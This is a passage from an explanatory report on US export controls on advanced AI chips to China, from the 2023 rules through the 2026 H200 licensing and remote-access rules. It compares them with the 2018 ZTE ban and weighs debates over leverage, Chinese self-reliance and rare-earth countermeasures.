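Total processing performance doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a good deal when a trained AI model is answering users. The H20 reads its memory quickly, so its low score understates how useful it was to Chinese companies.

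### Foreign subsidiaries and foreign factories

The 2023 package also dealt with evasion. BIS extended the chip controls to 43 more countries because reports suggested that buyers were using third countries to obtain restricted chips. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent evasion.

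Chinese chip designers posed a different problem because they could send their designs to TSMC. Manufacturers like TSMC had no technology for checking whether a design exceeded the limits. BIS therefore told them to treat a product as suspect if it has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A manufacturer that receives such a design has to investigate further before making it.

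In December 2024, BIS added two more foreign direct product rules, tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and put another 140 organisations on the Entity List, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS also began controlling sales of high-bandwidth memory.

### The reversals of 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

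In April 2025, the US government also tightened controls on China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, although the chip was below every published threshold. It did so under the 2022 rule, which allows BIS to notify an individual seller that it needs a licence if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July, the administration said it would grant licences for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume shipments of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

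The Affiliates Rule followed a similar course. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Without the rule, a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In November the administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce, after China announced broad controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason.

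### Selling the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 was far more powerful than the H20, the chip his administration had restricted that April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Sellers still need a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions. BIS still presumes it should refuse licences for faster chips and for sales to Chinese companies' units in most other countries.

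Several of the conditions protect American customers' supply. Exports must not delay their orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. A seller may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. For security, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

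Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." At a hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told him that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Meeks pointed out that BIS had added no Chinese companies to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Commerce Department had held back more than 100 listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

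ZTE Kangxun, which BIS had barred along with its parent in 2018, was one of the companies the United States cleared to buy H200s. Reuters reported the approval in July 2026 in an article carried by The Standard, citing documents and two unnamed sources. ZTE did not comment. ZTE Kangxun could not use the licence if BIS activated the suspended denial order.

By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had taken delivery. Kessler told the July hearing that "very few" had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which cites the Financial Times. Together, those deliveries were about 1 percent of the roughly two million chips that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered in January. Most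 reports put the limit on each licence at 75,000 chips, though the Financial Times put it at 100,000.

Beijing caused much of the delay. Chinese customs blocked H200s in January, and the government then conditionally approved more than 400,000 for three companies. Lutnick said in May that China's central government had kept companies from buying the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic suppliers. When deliveries began, Beijing told companies to keep the chips outside mainland China, though regulators allowed them to use Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can work with chips there over a network, so the instruction limits imports more than use.

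### Chinese companies' computing abroad

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left some exporters unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign units still needed licences. The units had needed them since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement into its own worldwide system. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington in late May 2026.

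The Bureau of Industry and Security responded on Sunday, May 31, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the 2023 requirement still applied. Legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga objected that this let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, even if obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without licences should report themselves.

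Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023, and BIS addressed it with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

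The rule defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance above 12 million. Each H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach that figure. That is about 1% of the chips one Chinese company could buy under a 75,000-chip licence. Operators must add together the totals for data centres they have networked to work as one. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

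The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for the agency to make about its own regulation.

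### How the chip rules compare with the ZTE ban

The chip rules, like the ZTE ban, work because Chinese companies want American products that they cannot easily replace. The reported orders for two million H200s suggest that this was still true in early 2026. But in 2018 Xi asked Trump to look into ZTE's case, and in 2026 the Chinese government held back purchases that the US government had approved.

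Trump has continued to ease controls while bargaining over trade, as he did for ZTE. The link to trade talks is clearest for the Affiliates Rule, which the administration suspended as part of a truce, and for the H20, because Lutnick himself described the trade deal. It is weaker for the H200, since officials defended those sales as good for American technology. The government collected money in both periods, but ZTE paid a penalty for its violations, while the 25 percent is a share of the sales.

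ZTE ended its ban by reaching a settlement, but a Chinese AI company can't do the same under the 2022 rule because the rule applies even if the company has committed no violation. Its access to the restricted chips depends on a licence or a change in the thresholds.

For most companies, the newer rules are also much narrower than ZTE's ban. The 2022 rule left Chinese phone makers free to buy ordinary processors, and it generally allowed repairs and software updates for advanced chips that customers had bought legally. Advanced Chinese chip factories face restrictions closer to ZTE's, since their suppliers need a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS refuses these licences by default.

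## Why the leverage worked, and what using it cost

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, presents the best-known theory of how states gain this kind of leverage. The term means a state's use of its control over hubs in global economic networks to spy on others or coerce them.

### Hubs and the states that control them

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate power, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to spread it by making trading countries depend on each other. Newcomers to a network prefer to connect to members that already have many connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Leaving a hub then puts a member at a disadvantage unless everyone else leaves too.

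Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, but a state can exploit a hub if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and the laws and agencies to compel its cooperation. The state can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The United States has used SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, both to track money and to cut off banks. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It is based in Belgium but kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its data to look for terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main demands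 in the nuclear talks.

The United States used its position on the internet mostly for surveillance. The National Security Agency could collect data in bulk because so much of the world's traffic passes through American companies and cables. But Washington lacked the legal tools to make technology companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. Farrell and Newman chose the two cases partly for this contrast, which supports their second condition.

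### How well the theory fits ZTE

Farrell and Newman mention the ZTE ban only in their conclusion, as an example of how targets respond, and do not analyse why it worked. They write that the ban "appears to have precipitated a major reconsideration" in Beijing of China's reliance on foreign chipmakers, citing a June 2018 *Financial Times* article.

The ZTE case meets both of their conditions. US export rules apply to a covered item wherever it goes, so the United States had legal power over ZTE's American suppliers and many foreign ones. BIS had the staff and regulations to use that power, and the 2017 settlement had given it a suspended denial order that it could activate.

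The hub is harder to find in ZTE's case than in international payments, where nearly every large bank relies on one organisation, SWIFT, for messages. ZTE bought from Qualcomm, Qorvo, Skyworks and many other companies, which had the US government in common. That looks more like ordinary dependence, where one country buys a good from another and has no substitute. Farrell and Newman treat such dependence as a separate source of power, and they accept that China's response to the ban was partly an attempt to reduce it. TSMC fits their theory better because it made advanced chips for designers in many countries, and the United States used its control over TSMC's tools to restrict Huawei's chip supply.

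Chips also differ from payments in ways that weaken the leverage over time. Huawei stockpiled chips, which a bank can't do with payment messages, and smugglers can carry chips across a border. Anyone building a rival to SWIFT has to persuade thousands of banks to join, whereas China can pay its own companies to make a substitute chip and press others to buy it, even if it is worse.

Chips have some network features. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023) that international telecoms standards specify many American chip products. A company whose equipment has to work with everyone else's may have no practical alternative to them.

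Other critics doubt that the leverage is as strong as it looks. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control system, questions whether chip controls are as potent as the theory implies. Mark Dallas, a political scientist at Union College, warned in a 2024 paper for the Wilson Center that American controls risk relying on "mirage" chokepoints, because supporters and critics alike misjudge how the industry now organises production. ZTE's chokepoint was real, and the ban stopped the company in 24 days. But the ban covered every American item ZTE used, whereas a rule covering one class of chip leaves buyers more ways around it.

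### April 2018 as a turning point

Allen's main argument is that the ZTE ban, not the US controls of October 2022, was the decisive moment for China's chip strategy. He writes that Chinese leaders had seen a domestic chip industry as one economic goal among many, but after the ban they saw dependence on American chips as a threat to national security.

He offers three kinds of evidence. The first is a July 2018 series of articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The articles described 35 technologies that China had to buy from American, Japanese and European suppliers and would find extremely hard to make itself. Seven of them directly concerned semiconductors.

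Allen quotes a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told China's top legislators in November 2018 that the country had to avoid "repeating this disaster" and learn its lesson about importing key components. Allen also quotes Xi, who said the same month that foreign protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". Xi did not name ZTE in the passages Allen quotes, but he had begun pressing for self-reliance within a week of the ban, when he set out plans for "independent and innovative development" at a national conference on April 21, 2018, according to Lawfare.

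The third kind of evidence is China's spending. Chinese companies, with government support, bought far more chips and chipmaking machines than they needed at the time, which industry executives called "non-market demand". China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, had started with $21 billion in 2014, and the government added $35 billion in 2019. Local governments set up 15 more funds worth $25 billion. Allen says the subsidies also shifted away from the most profitable opportunities and towards replacing foreign technology.

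The timing of the new money is a problem for Allen's argument. Firstpost's *China will consider accelerating its chip making technologies*, published in April 2018, reported that the Big Fund had closed a new round of about $32 billion in March, a month before the ban. This is probably the money Allen dates to 2019. If so, the ban can't explain the size of the round, though it may explain how China spent it. Two people told the reporters that the fund would now put more into designing chips at home, rather than uses such as financing overseas deals.

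China's ambition to replace foreign chips also predated the ban. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan for high-tech industry, called for Chinese products to largely replace imports in key industries by 2025. Allen acknowledges this and claims that the ban made an existing goal urgent.

### What half a million newspaper articles show

*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of Allen's dating. It counts how often certain terms appeared each month in 482,220 articles about technology and innovation that Chinese official newspapers published from 2005 to 2021. One group of terms, labelled "decoupling", included "chokepoint", "self-reliance" and "indigenous research". Use of these terms first rose in April 2018. Before then, only security-focused newspapers had shown much interest in the subject, and only sporadically. Afterwards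 it spread to general, economic and industry papers.

Newspapers could have changed their language without the government changing its policy, so the researchers also searched documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the cabinet. Mentions of "chokepoint" or of a "whole-of-nation system" for technology also jumped in these documents starting in 2018. In his speech on the five-year plan that began in 2016, Xi linked national security to technology only once. For the next plan, he called security "a prerequisite for development".

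The same data suggest that China had already turned towards self-reliance once before the ZTE ban. The use of terms such as "network security" rose sharply in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how American technology companies helped the agency spy. By 2016, national policy documents described China's core technologies as "controlled by others", a phrase Allen associates with the period after the ban.

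Monthly counts also can't fully separate the effect of the ban from that of the trade war, which was escalating that spring. Firstpost's sources said both had rattled China's leaders. Allen lists other influences, including American sanctions on Huawei and the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, and the Dutch government's decision to block exports of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The articles' content suggests that ZTE was the trigger, at least for April. The *Study Times*, which the party publishes for its officials, called the ban the biggest "alarm" for China's industrial and technological security since the country began opening its economy.

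Farrell and Newman wrote the study with two others, so it is not an independent check on their theory. But its finding on the date supports Allen, who used different sources.

### Did the 2022 controls cost less?

Allen argues that a government that cuts off customers usually gives up some future leverage, because they then have a reason to find other suppliers. He compares this to Russia, whose use of gas as a weapon pushed Europe to plan for doing without it. But a new control reduces future leverage only through the extra effort it provokes. If China was already doing all it could to replace American chips, as Allen's dating suggests, the October 2022 controls gave up little leverage. One senior US official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort "was already an eleven" before then.

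The official's conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is doubtful, and the official was defending a policy. Even if the Chinese government was trying as hard as it could, Chinese companies were not. A company equipping a data centre in early 2022 could still buy Nvidia's best chips and had little commercial reason to accept a weaker Chinese one. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that American controls pushed Chinese organisations that had been less committed to replacing US technology to join the effort. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) likewise describes companies that once preferred American chips and now design products for Chinese ones. The later controls thus gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win with subsidies alone.

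The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives a more moderate account in *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), in which the ZTE ban served as a warning and the controls of 2022 and 2023 intensified the push. Spending figures are consistent with this. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53 percent in early 2025, although overall investment in chips dipped slightly.

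### Lewis's warning and the case for delay

Jim Lewis, who had once led a Commerce Department team on high-tech trade with China, warned about the ZTE ban's effects while it was still in force. In CSIS's *ZTE and Building America's Competitors* (2018), he agreed that ZTE deserved punishment but predicted that the ban would draw in foreign suppliers and strengthen Beijing's wish to replace American companies. He would have imposed large additional fines and let American companies keep selling parts to ZTE.

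His precedent was US export controls on satellites. In the 1990s the United States began to treat commercial satellites and their components as weapons, so a satellite worth millions needed an American export licence if it contained a single $12 American part. European companies started making the parts themselves and within a few years were advertising satellites free of US controls, while China's space programme continued.

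Lewis thought export bans would "at best" slow China down, which supporters of the controls consider a good result. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls delay China's most advanced AI and give the United States time to speed up deployment of its own. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a few years' delay is worth a permanent loss of customers. Delay is worth more if AI is advancing quickly and an early lead brings lasting advantages, and less if China catches up and American companies can't win the market back.

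It also depends on whether American companies would have kept those customers anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chips with solar panels and electric cars. The United States placed no such controls on those two industries, but Chinese companies still overtook their foreign competitors. In the case of cars, a supply chain that Tesla had built up helped them. If chips were heading the same way, holding back in 2018 or 2022 would have preserved less leverage than Lewis hoped.

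### Effects on trade and companies

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, measured how four rounds of US controls on China between 2020 and 2023 affected trade. It used monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials. It compared the change in exports that the controls affected with the change in exports that they did not, and used the second change to estimate what would have happened without the controls (a method called difference-in-differences).

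| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | Down 21 percent |
| US chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant change |
| Other countries' chipmaking equipment | Up 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year |
| EU chipmaking equipment | Up 139 percent |
| Japanese chipmaking equipment | Up 65 percent |

As Lewis had predicted, foreign suppliers sold more equipment when the United States restricted its own exports. The increase took about eight months to appear and was larger after the 2023 controls than after those of 2022. Some of it may have been stockpiling, as Chinese factories hurried to buy machines before the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own rules. Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment to China fell, however, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry.

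The 21 percent figure probably understates the effect on advanced chips because the trade categories mix them with ordinary chips that remained legal to sell. Customs data also record where a chip was shipped from, so an Nvidia chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to China may not count as an American export.

Research on individual companies suggests that export controls hurt American suppliers. Bonnet and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Crosignani and others, which found that US suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers subject to controls. The suppliers' profits, market value and employment suffered, while the Chinese companies rearranged their supply chains. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a study which found that targeted Chinese companies that relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less innovative.

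### Chinese chips in 2026

In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* appeared to settle the argument in Lewis's favour. It cited a Morgan Stanley analysis, reported by the *South China Morning Post*, of 229 companies that had listed on Shanghai's technology exchange since 2022. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 were working on a chokepoint, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain.

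These figures show that investors are backing companies that want to replace foreign technology, but not that any of these companies has succeeded. A company can raise money to develop a chipmaking machine years before it sells one that works.

Market share can mislead too. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. If Chinese buyers get 60 foreign chips and 40 domestic ones, the domestic share is 40 percent. If export controls then cut the foreign chips to 40, the domestic share rises to 50 percent, even though China makes no more chips than before and buyers get 20 fewer.

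The capabilities of Chinese chips are better evidence. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released models that can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is progress from 2018, when ZTE could not finish its products without American parts. But running a model to answer users' questions is easier to spread across weaker chips than training a new one.

China has made the most progress with older types of chips. Its capacity to make them grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025, according to the CSIS study that cites TrendForce, and it now has about half of global capacity.

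That growth fits Lewis's forecast that China would work to replace American suppliers. Supporters of the controls can point to the most advanced chips. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese companies still cannot build the ultra-precise machines needed to make those chips, and the length of the delay depends heavily on when they can build them.

### China's rare-earth leverage

China has also acquired leverage of its own. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make international production chains more dependent on it to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. Allen quotes the speech as evidence that China's strategy after ZTE went beyond self-reliance.

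Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts, gave China the means. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply. It dominated such materials long before the ZTE ban, but it lacked some of the legal tools that Farrell and Newman's second condition requires, and it created them after the American measures. Tan and colleagues note that China passed a new export control law and several rules against foreign sanctions in 2020 and 2021, and that officials proposed some of them within two weeks of Huawei's listing in 2019.

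Farrell and Newman have since argued that China's rare-earth controls forced the United States to make concessions in 2025. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the return of H20 licences fit that account, because both came with trade deals that involved rare earths.

China's leverage has the same weakness as America's, because using it encourages customers to look for other suppliers. *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, predicts that Beijing will use its supply chains as a weapon more often, possibly causing the United States significant short-term harm. It recommends that the United States produce more at home and work more closely with allies on supply.
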